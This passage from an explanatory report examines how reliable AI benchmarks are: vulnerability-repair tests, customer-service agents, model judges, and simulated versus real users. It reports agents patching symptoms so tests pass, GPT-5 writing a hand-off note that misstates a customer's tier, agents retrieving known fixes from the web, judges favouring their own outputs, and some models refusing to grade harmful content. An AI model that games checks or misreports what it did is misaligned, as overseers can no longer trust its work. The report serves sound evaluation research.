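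Not all of those fixes left the program open to attack. In the PHP example, the defensive fix removes the crash but breaks a feature. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that maintainers' tests can depend on where the root cause is and how the maintainers preferred to fix it, as well as on whether the flaw is gone. A safe fix with a different design might therefore fail those tests.

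In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish fixes that leave a security flaw in place from fixes that break something else. For each of the 213 C and C++ tasks, they generated more inputs that crash the original program, to check whether the flaw was gone. They also ran harmless inputs and compared the results with those of a fix they had checked by hand. The best three of 11 agents passed more than 97% of tasks when the only test was the original crashing input. With the additional crashing inputs, they passed 75% to 82%, so in roughly a fifth of tasks a slightly different attack still worked. When the fix also had to preserve normal behaviour, they passed about half.

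One task in an older benchmark involved a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a program passes 15 or more arguments to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in its code, the compiler sometimes failed to do this when there were exactly 15. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as the list and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers fixed the compiler, while the agent added a check where the crash occurred to confirm that the first argument was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but another function that reads its arguments the same way still failed. And if the first argument happened to be a list itself, the program would unpack it by mistake and return a wrong answer without warning.

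Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which the fault lies outside the functions named in the crash report, because agents are most likely to patch only the symptom in such tasks. The drop from 97% to about half is therefore probably larger than it would be for a typical security bug.

The same agent can also score differently under different test conditions. Le and colleagues found that telling an agent how to build and test the project raised its success rate at stopping crashes in C and C++ by about 20 points. Some agents also found the developers' fix on the web or in the project's history, so their passing scores reflected their ability to search as well as their ability to repair code.

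### A right outcome can hide a wrong procedure

Code tests check what a program does when it runs. Agents that deal with customers also make promises, quote rules and spend money along the way, and a check of the final outcome can miss all of that. The benchmark τ-bench gives an agent a simulated customer, company rules, and tools for reading and changing a database. It measures success mainly by whether the database ends in the right state.

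Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reassessed three models on the benchmark's retail and airline tasks. They kept its verdict but added six conditions. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions. They counted a success as a failure if the agent violated any of these conditions.

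| Model | Retail, original | Retail, with the six conditions | Airline, original | Airline, with the six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

About 27% of GPT-5's apparent successes in retail involved a violation, compared with 76% of Mistral's. Mistral scored higher than Kimi in retail on the original measure, but lower with the extra conditions.

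In one airline task, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, then passed the case to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The benchmark gave full marks because the agent had consulted the record and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she wasn't due. In another task, Kimi booked the correct flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

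GPT-5 was also the judge that checked conversations for violations, including its own conversations. The researchers reviewed 150 of its assessments by hand and agreed with 89% of them. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed at least 93% of the flags for each model. Even if a tenth of its flags were wrong, GPT-5's retail score would rise only from 0.58 to about 0.60. But reviewing flagged conversations can't show how many violations the judge missed, so the true scores could be lower.

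The all-or-nothing rule is also debatable because it counts an unanswered question as heavily as an unauthorised payment, and few companies would regard the two as equally serious. GPT-5's score of 0.58 is the share of tasks it completed without any violation that the judge noticed. Some of the tasks it completed with violations may still have been acceptable in practice.

In one of these tasks, the check would also have penalised good work. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow her to cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered a new booking on another day. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The benchmark recorded a success because the database hadn't changed. If the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have recorded a failure.

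### Tests that reject correct work

False alarms are common in SWE-bench too. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

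The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one particular way of writing the solution. One issue in pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, was a request for its diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The developers' fix included a new function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check what its code does.

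In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the task description leaves out. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three separate problems with one function in a single change. The task description covers only the third problem, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they were given and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16% of all 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 in the same way, so the true share could be higher.

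A model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. A better score on such tasks may mean only that a model was trained on more material about these projects. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but a second OpenAI audit in 2026 found that many tests in SWE-bench Pro also reject correct work.

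Faults in the testing software can also cause correct work to fail. Agents often write their own tests, as careful programmers do. Le and colleagues describe a case in which an agent fixed the bug correctly and added a test to a file that the benchmark later tried to modify. The two edits conflicted, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

These findings also matter for METR's comparison, which assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR looked for exceptions among 31 failing changes across 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. But it hadn't chosen those changes at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that exceptions may be more common on hard tasks. If 16% of the tasks in METR's sample had unfair tests, and every one of those tests had rejected a good change, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. That is an extreme case,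 since agents also get hard tasks wrong, but it shows how false alarms can offset false passes in a total score. This doesn't help a maintainer decide whether to accept a particular change, because errors on other tasks don't make the test result for that change more reliable.

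## When can one AI model be trusted to grade another?

Evaluators have good reason to trust a model judge when it compares answers with a sound reference, and when its verdicts mostly match those of people who independently grade some of the same answers. Judges are less dependable on matters of taste and subtle harms. Even an excellent judge can go wrong if the software that prepares its input leaves something out.

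### How a model judge reaches a verdict

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, used a model judge to grade AI agents on data analysis. The agents worked through 68 projects, one of them a study of Netflix's markets, and answered 2,225 requests along the way. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded each answer in four steps:

1. The judge receives the request, a reference answer and the agent's answer. The reference answer comes from code that the researchers had already run and reviewed.
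2. It picks out the items in the reference answer that the request asks for and ignores the rest.
3. It compares those items with the agent's answer under a written rubric. For example, 22245 matches 22245.00, but 0.12 doesn't match 0.125, and a ranking must be in the right order unless items tie.
4. It writes a short comparison, then gives a score of 1 if every requested item is right and 0 if any is wrong or missing.

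The researchers averaged the scores within each project, then averaged those results across projects, so an answer in a short project counts for more than one in a long project. The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48%.

Many judges work without a reference answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were the first to study the method systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and called it "LLM-as-a-judge". They wanted to grade chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewriting it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up.

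A judge can choose the better of two answers or score a single answer. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since 100 chatbots make 4,950 pairs. Scoring answers singly takes fewer judgments, but the scores may miss small differences and are more likely to shift when evaluators change the judge. Evaluators can give the judge a reference answer with either method.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also tested for several kinds of error, which later researchers have looked for in newer judge models.

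### Order and length

To test whether the order of two answers matters, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. This is a hard test, because even a person might struggle to choose between two nearly equal answers.

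To reduce the effect of answer order, the researchers asked the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They also tried adding three worked examples to GPT-4's instructions, which raised its consistency to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost. They warned that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate.

The order of the answers still affects much newer judges. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested 15 of them on answers assembled from true and false statements, so the researchers knew which answers were best. Their estimates imply that Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, though this figure is very rough because it comes from a single set of 30 answers. GPT-5.1 would choose the first about 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-chat only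 about 8%. But because the judges saw every pair in both orders, the bias largely cancelled out. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 both identified all five of the best answers in each set they judged.

A judge's bias toward longer answers is harder to deal with. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues found a similar divide between cheap and expensive judges. They added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some answers. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate one, although it marked down obvious filler. It also always preferred answers with formatting, such as headings and bullet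 points, to plain ones.

Five of the cheaper judges found only 50% to 80% of the best answers. Extra comparisons didn't help because the judges kept making the same mistake. Reversing the order of the answers didn't help either, since the wordier answer has the same advantage in both positions. Most of the leading models found all the best answers, but some of them judged only one to three sets.

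A judge's preference for longer answers can be justified. In one collection of machine-written summaries, people tended to rate the longer ones higher. Correcting the judge's ranking for length reduced the share of the best summaries it found from 52% to 43%.

The judge's choices alone can't show whether a preference for elaborate answers is a bias. Suppose an answer's appeal to the judge is θ + cx, where θ is the answer's real quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers. If every elaborate answer were one point better and the bias one point smaller, each sum would be the same, and so would every predicted choice. Xu, Zeng and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and learned nothing more about c. To measure the bias, evaluators have to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version,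 or collect some human verdicts they trust.

### Favouritism and difficult problems

A model may also favour its own answers when it acts as a judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude v1 gave themselves win rates 10% and 25% higher, respectively, than people gave them. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the study had too little data to establish whether self-preference was real. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) reports that later research has found a systematic bias towards a judge's own outputs and towards similar models used in its training data.

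This bias doesn't necessarily decide the result. Xu, Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro both as the judge and as one of the five models tested, and it gave itself the lowest score, 32%. It may still have favoured itself, since people might have scored it even lower. Evaluators can avoid this favouritism by choosing a judge unrelated to any of the models under test, but the earlier studies of correlated errors showed that a judge from another company may still share some of those models' mistakes.

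A judge may also be unable to solve the problem it is grading. When GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 attempts. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced it to 3. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. A later model would probably do much better on these elementary questions, but evaluators usually want to test new models on problems near the limit of what any model can do, where the judge may be no more capable than the model it grades. Feuer and colleagues cite a finding that, in this situation, statistical correction can at best halve the number of trusted labels evaluators need.

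### Judges that pass too much

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether model judges and people agree on the quality of 24 explanations of software bugs. Twelve people with a background in software, mostly graduate students, passed or failed each explanation on four criteria. Three models then graded the same explanations under the same rubric.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by the judges | Judges' agreement with people |
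|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests a useful next step | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 90% | 58% |

The judges were far more lenient than people on brevity, the most subjective criterion. Participants rated it the hardest to apply and did not agree unanimously on any explanation. The judges were much more consistent. Grok 4.1 Fast graded each explanation for brevity 12 times and gave the same verdict every time on 92% of them. But 99% of its verdicts were passes, so its consistency is very weak evidence of its accuracy.

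The data don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the other three criteria. A judge that passed every explanation would agree with people 91%, 78% and 90% of the time, because that is how often people passed them. The three judges' average agreement was lower on each criterion. Each of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half the participants on all three criteria, so no judge could have agreed with people more often than one that passed everything, and the sample had no clear failures for a judge to find.

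GPT-5-mini wrote all 24 explanations and was one of the three judges. It was the strictest judge on every criterion, so the leniency doesn't seem to come from a model favouring its own work.

### What an agreement rate can hide

Cohen's kappa, κ, is a measure of agreement that allows for this problem. Let p₀ be the share of items on which two graders agree, and let pₑ be the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Then:

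κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with people about brevity 57.6% of the time. Grok's pass rate was 99% and people's was 58%, so chance alone would produce 58.2% agreement, and kappa is about −0.01. Kappa is also below 0.1 for the other two judges.

A high agreement rate can come with a much lower kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 verdicts about unsafe answers, but kappa was only 0.67 because most answers were safe and agreement on those was easy. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge of harmful counselling replies with two experts. They agreed on 78% to 87% of replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The study's other figures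 imply that most replies were harmful, so a judge that flagged every reply would have agreed with the experts about as often.

#### An audit with a high kappa

The data-analysis judge did much better. Xu, Lu and colleagues had three people regrade 450 answers, 150 each, without seeing the judge's verdicts or reasoning.

| | People found it correct | People found it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
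| Judge passed the answer | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge failed the answer | 9 | 212 | 221 |

People and the judge agreed on 419 answers, or 93.1%. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or about 0.86. On a commonly used scale, any value above 0.8 counts as almost perfect agreement.

Even so, 22 of the 229 answers that the judge passed (9.6%) were wrong. The researchers say they selected 225 passed and 225 failed answers, which doesn't quite match their table, but using 225 would change the figure only to 9.8%.

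The detection rate, d, and the false-alarm rate, a, can't be read straight from the table, because the researchers chose the sample so that the judge had passed about half the answers. In the full benchmark, the five agents' average score was about 41%, so the judge passed fewer than half. The sample alone would suggest a d of 91%, since the judge failed 212 of the 234 wrong answers, and an a of 4%, since it failed 9 of the 216 correct ones.

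The audit does give sound estimates of two other quantities: the share of passed answers that are wrong (9.6%) and the share of failed answers that are correct (4.1%). Evaluators must combine these with the judge's actual pass rate to find d and a. At a pass rate of 41%, the judge passes 410 of every 1,000 answers, of which about 39 are wrong, and fails 590, of which about 566 are wrong. It catches 566 of the 605 wrong answers, so d is about 94%. It also fails 24 of the 395 correct answers, so a is about 6%.

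The difference can be much larger. Suppose another judge had the same audit table but passed 90% of answers in use. Of 1,000 answers, it would pass 900, about 86 of them wrong, and fail 100, about 96 of them wrong. It would catch only about 96 of the 182 wrong answers (53%), even though its kappa in the balanced audit would still be 0.86.

The sample was also balanced across six subject areas, although sports accounts for only 3 of the 68 projects, so an exact estimate would have to allow for this too. The human auditors used the same reference answers as the judge, so the audit couldn't reveal errors in those answers.

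### Judges of harmful answers

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) provides some of the most favourable evidence about safety judges. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 models with up to five sets of instructions on 534 examples. Six of the eight tasks involved spotting bad content, including harmful advice, instructions for illegal acts and successful jailbreaks, in which a user gets round a model's safety training. The other two involved comparing statements or checking facts against a reference. They discarded the weaker models and instructions in stages, leaving 12 models and three sets of instructions.

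GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad answers the judge catches. Several open models also did well. When the researchers repeated every judgement five times, agreement between the runs was at least 95.5% for each of the remaining combinations.

These results may be slightly too favourable. One person labelled all the examples, only 34 were jailbreaks, and the researchers used the same examples to choose the best combination and to score it. The sample also had similar numbers of good and bad answers, so an F1 score of 0.96 could mean that a judge catches 96% of bad answers and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. If only 1% of a real system's answers are bad, that judge would flag about 49 answers in 1,000, and about 40 of them would be harmless.

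Some models used as safety judges, particularly Llama 3.3, occasionally refused to grade harmful content, and content filters blocked so many inputs that the researchers had to leave out OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Evaluators who drop ungraded answers may therefore exclude some of the most harmful ones. Asking a judge to review its own first verdict also lowered accuracy in nearly every case.

Other audits have found agreement comparable to that between people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two model judges with three people on 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers. The judges agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other, and gave final answers exactly the same score on a five-point scale 87% of the time. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found kappas between 0.81 and 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

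Judges' errors vary in kind more than these statistics suggest. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a safety judge against two experts on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 unsafe responses, which involved subtle harms, and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6%, but that is 26 divided by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of them. It also wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe responses.

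*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech and other audio, found the opposite imbalance in a check of 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses (1.6%) but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%), often because they mentioned a dangerous topic. Scores from this judge would therefore understate a model's safety, while scores from the first would overstate it.

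A judge's reliability also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at judging the safety of advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. The researchers had no correct labels, so they measured how often a judge agreed with itself and with other judges, since at least one of two contradictory judgements must be wrong.

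### What reaches the judge

An audit can't show that the judge received an incomplete record if the people in the audit read the same incomplete record. Xia and colleagues, who found the 53 blank steps mentioned earlier, therefore set out four obligations for the software that prepares a judge's input:

1. The text must keep everything that the evaluation requires.
2. The programs that check the text must cover every requirement.
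3. A failed check must stop the evaluation from going further.
4. The judge must read exactly the text that passed the last check.

The evaluation they studied violated all four, although the third and fourth violations appeared only in tests designed to provoke them. The steps were blank because the software copied only the agents' messages. Agents often act without writing a message, and the record stores the action, such as a database search, in a separate field. Every file matched its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, but a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. A file that was incomplete from the start will also match.

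The researchers then measured how much the missing actions affected the results. The original evaluation was meant to test whether judges spot more errors when they can see what happened after a step. From each of 30 agent runs, the researchers took one incorrect step and one earlier correct step. The judge saw the record either up to the step being graded or for the whole run. It graded each step twice, and the researchers counted a step as flagged only if the judge reported an error both times. The table shows how many steps out of 30 Claude Opus 5 flagged.

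| | Incorrect steps, record up to the step | Incorrect steps, whole run | Correct steps, record up to the step | Correct steps, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions missing | 2 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Actions restored | 20 | 22 | 2 | 2 |

With the actions missing, seeing the whole run added 15 flags on incorrect steps and only 2 on correct ones, a net effect of 13 that made the later record look useful. With the actions restored, it added 2 flags on incorrect steps and none on correct ones, so almost all of the apparent benefit had come from the missing actions.

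For every blank step in the shorter records, Opus 5 answered at least once that it couldn't decide, but the scoring treated those answers as "no error". Four other judges often gave a verdict on the blank steps anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank incorrect steps and 22 of the 27 blank correct ones, although its input contained none of the actions. Its verdicts gave no sign that anything was missing. To find the fault, someone had to compare the judge's input with the original record.

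For the third and fourth obligations, the researchers replaced the judge with a small program that recorded what it read. When one step failed, the later steps still ran and delivered the faulty text. In another test, the researchers altered a file after its last check, and the program read the altered version.

The researchers then introduced 19 faults and added three controls, one at a time. Stopping after any failure blocked 11 faults, rechecking files before use blocked four more, and matching every tool result with a request blocked another three. The remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran. These controls would still have missed a change to a file's line endings made before the first recorded hash. The researchers chose this evaluation because they already knew about the missing actions, so the study doesn't show how common such faults are.

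### Conditions for relying on a judge

A judge needs a criterion it can apply to the text it is given. The data-analysis judge had a reference answer and exact rules for comparing numbers, whereas the judges of bug explanations had to decide what counted as brief. Evaluators can often make a vague criterion more precise, for instance by setting a word limit or listing the facts an answer must contain. If people still disagree about the criterion, their disagreement limits how well any judge can match them.

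People who check an AI judge must reach their own verdicts before seeing the judge's. Xu, Lu and colleagues also used an AI agent to sort wrong answers by type of error. People who hadn't seen its labels agreed with it on 81.5% of 200 cases. When people reviewed another 200 cases with the labels and supporting evidence in view, they accepted 89%, even though this set deliberately included borderline cases. The labels may have influenced them, or the evidence may have helped them see why a label was right. Either way, the 89% figure is weaker evidence that the judge and a person would independently agree.

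Evaluators can find some unreliable judges before anyone grades answers by hand. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that edits answers to test a judge. The score should stay the same when an edit preserves the meaning and change when an edit alters it. A judge that passes every answer would do perfectly on the first test and fail the second. In early trials with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was robust across all the tests, and small changes in formatting or wording could affect scores. Feuer and colleagues also found that sensitivity to formatting was generally large and differed considerably between judges. Evaluators should therefore repeat these tests when they change the model, the instructions or the format of the answers.

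It also helps to compare a judge's scores with a later result that doesn't depend on the judge. Porbeck and colleagues gave the bug explanations to models that tried to repair the code, then ran the test that had originally failed. In one set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of repairs passed when the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34% in the bottom quarter and 50% with no explanation. This is encouraging, but easier bugs may have led to both better explanations and more successful repairs, and a program, not the judge, measured two of the criteria included in the scores.

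Finally, the error rate has to be low enough for the decision being made. At the rates found in the audit, the data-analysis judge's false passes and false alarms largely cancel out, so the agents' average score of 41% would have been about 39.5% if people had graded every answer. The judge is accurate enough to show that the agents fail on most requests. It may not be accurate enough to rank GPT-5.4 above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored two points lower, because its errors could differ between the two. About one in ten of the answers it passes is wrong, which is a more serious problem for a company that acts on each of them.

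## Do exam questions, simulated users and pre-release checks predict results with real people?

Exam questions and simulated users often predict better results than real people get, though they sometimes predict worse ones. One of the largest gaps is in medical advice. In a randomised study, Bean and colleagues (2025) had members of the public use language models on medical scenarios. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) report in *SymptomAI* that accuracy in that study was about 95% when the models worked directly from the written scenarios, but about 35% when laypeople supplied the information.

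### From a written case to a patient

Breda and colleagues attribute most of that drop to details that people left out or described wrongly. A written scenario usually gives the model all the relevant symptoms in clear language. A person with a severe headache may not mention a stiff neck, because they don't know the two could be connected.

Testing people and models separately doesn't show how well they will do together. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews 19 studies of self-triage, deciding whether and where to seek care. Language models were right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, and laypeople 47.3% to 62.4%. A person using a model may do worse than the model alone, because they also have to describe the problem properly and take the advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*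 (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports from interviews that people tend to let the technology gather and analyse information, then make the final decision themselves.

If missing information causes much of the drop, an assistant that asks more questions should be more accurate. Breda and colleagues tested this with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, who described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as accurate if the participant's actual diagnosis was among the first five entries. On average, these four versions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Versions that asked standard medical questions were accurate 77.5%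 of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, but this difference could be due to chance.

These participants had real symptoms, but the researchers had to accept a weaker reference standard. They could score only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and they relied on those people to report it correctly. They also scored the assistant's list, not what participants did after reading it, so someone whose correct diagnosis was listed fourth might still have acted on the first. The study's claim that the assistant was more accurate than clinicians also calls for caution, because the clinicians saw only the transcripts and couldn't ask questions or examine anyone.

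### Where the answer gets lost

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) traced such losses more closely, using exam questions instead of medical cases. The study used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, each answered every question 50 times. The main study recruited 650 paid participants, who answered some questions alone and others after chatting with one of the two models. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

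The exam usually lets the model reply only with a letter, and scores from this format were a poor guide to people's accuracy when using the model, differing from it by an average of 21 percentage points across subjects and models. When the researchers let the model answer in its own words, as a chatbot normally would, the average difference fell to 10 points. Evaluators can therefore remove much of the error without recruiting anyone. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a similar argument about tests of consumer health chatbots.

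Even the better version of the exam exaggerated the difference between the two models. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama, but people who used GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people who used Llama. The difference was 5 points when participants had to attempt each question before consulting the model. A company choosing between a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one might reasonably choose differently after seeing those figures.

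To find out where correct answers were lost, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts but a participant using the same model got wrong. The table shows what the model had told the participant by the end of those conversations.

| Model's answer to the participant | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36% | 23% |
| Wrong | 21% | 43% |
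| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In about a third of the GPT-4o conversations, the participant received the correct answer and chose another one. In the rest, the model never gave the correct answer, though it had done so 50 times out of 50 in the exam. The participants' wording accounts for much of this. In 69% of the GPT-4o conversations, the first real question wasn't a close copy of the exam question, and people often left out something essential. For example, in one exam question a number rounds to 500, and the task is to choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it couldn't be. Someone who asks the chatbot only "which numbers round to 500?" may get a good explanation and still choose the wrong option.

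These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the conversations, including those it took part in. The participants were also paid very little to answer questions someone else had set, so they may have tried less hard than people with a problem of their own.

People using a model sometimes answered more accurately than the model did alone. With GPT-4o, their accuracy was lower than the model's own on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With Llama, it was lower on 39% and higher on 44%, partly because people noticed some of its mistakes. Participants who attempted a question before asking a model corrected 54% of their wrong answers after the conversation and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. So an exam score can overstate how well people will do with a strong model and understate how well they will do with a weak one.

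### How a simulated user works

A simulated user lets evaluators include the conversation without the expense of recruiting people. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, the language model that plays the customer works as follows:

1. The simulator receives a written instruction that describes the customer's goal and constraints, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.
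2. It writes the customer's first message, and the agent replies.
3. The simulator reads the reply and writes the next message, and the two continue until the conversation ends and the benchmark checks the database.

The simulator therefore affects the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the simulator controls when the agent learns each fact and, in some benchmarks, takes actions of its own. If a simulated customer forgets to mention that she must arrive before noon, a competent agent may book the wrong flight. *UserProxyBench* scores simulators separately from agents to catch such mistakes, but it measures only whether simulators follow their instructions, so one that scores well could still behave unlike real customers.

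In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI tools that advise emergency patients on how urgently they need care, the simulated patient couldn't answer "not sure". Real patients often don't know whether a pain is getting worse or when a fever began, and a tool that handles definite answers well may go wrong when it doesn't get one. The study also assessed the two tools against urgency levels that nurses had set after seeing the patients and measuring their vital signs, information that neither tool received. Some disagreements with the nurses may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor judgement by the tool.

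### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 adults, who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks with the benchmark's usual agent. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much the groups differed from one another. They then compared the human results with those from 31 simulators.

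The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones, and Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave all their details at the start. They seldom expressed real uncertainty, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting.

They summarised each simulator's realism in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: style of communication, how the user gives information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. For each measured behaviour, such as how often users express uncertainty, the researchers compared the simulator's rate, M, with the human rate, H:

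score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people express uncertainty in 10% of messages and a simulator does so in 5%, the score is 100 × 2 × 5 / 15, or about 67. The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and the sixth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. Comparing people with other people gave 92.7.

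The index understates how well simulators predict an agent's success rate. About 7 of the 16.7 points between DeepSeek and people come from communication style, including politeness, length and punctuation, which may not affect whether the agent succeeds. The researchers also compared success rates directly, sorting tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaging the differences within each level. The average difference was 8.1 percentage points between groups of people and 9.6 points between people and GPT-4o, the best simulator on this measure. The worst of the 16 simulators in the main comparison differed from people by 22 points. A well-chosen simulator can therefore predict success at each level of difficulty nearly as well as a second group of people can, though it may still be wrong about individual tasks.

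A stronger model does not necessarily make a better simulated user. GPT-5 had a lower index than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four models trained by their developers to imitate people or simulate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models. *UserProxyBench* cites earlier work in which purpose-built simulators were more human-like than ordinary assistants, so special training may help on some tasks but not carry over to others. At least three of the four models were also small and may have had trouble with long, detailed instructions.

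Simulators were less suitable as judges of the conversation. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the rating scale and its human-likeness by 55%. The benchmark's pass-or-fail result had little connection with how people rated the interaction. A customer who is refused a refund may be satisfied by a clear explanation or furious at a rude one, but the database is the same in both cases.

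Zhou and colleagues' participants were playing a role and had no money or holiday at stake, so even this comparison isn't a fully direct test. Real customers may be more impatient or work harder to get what they want.

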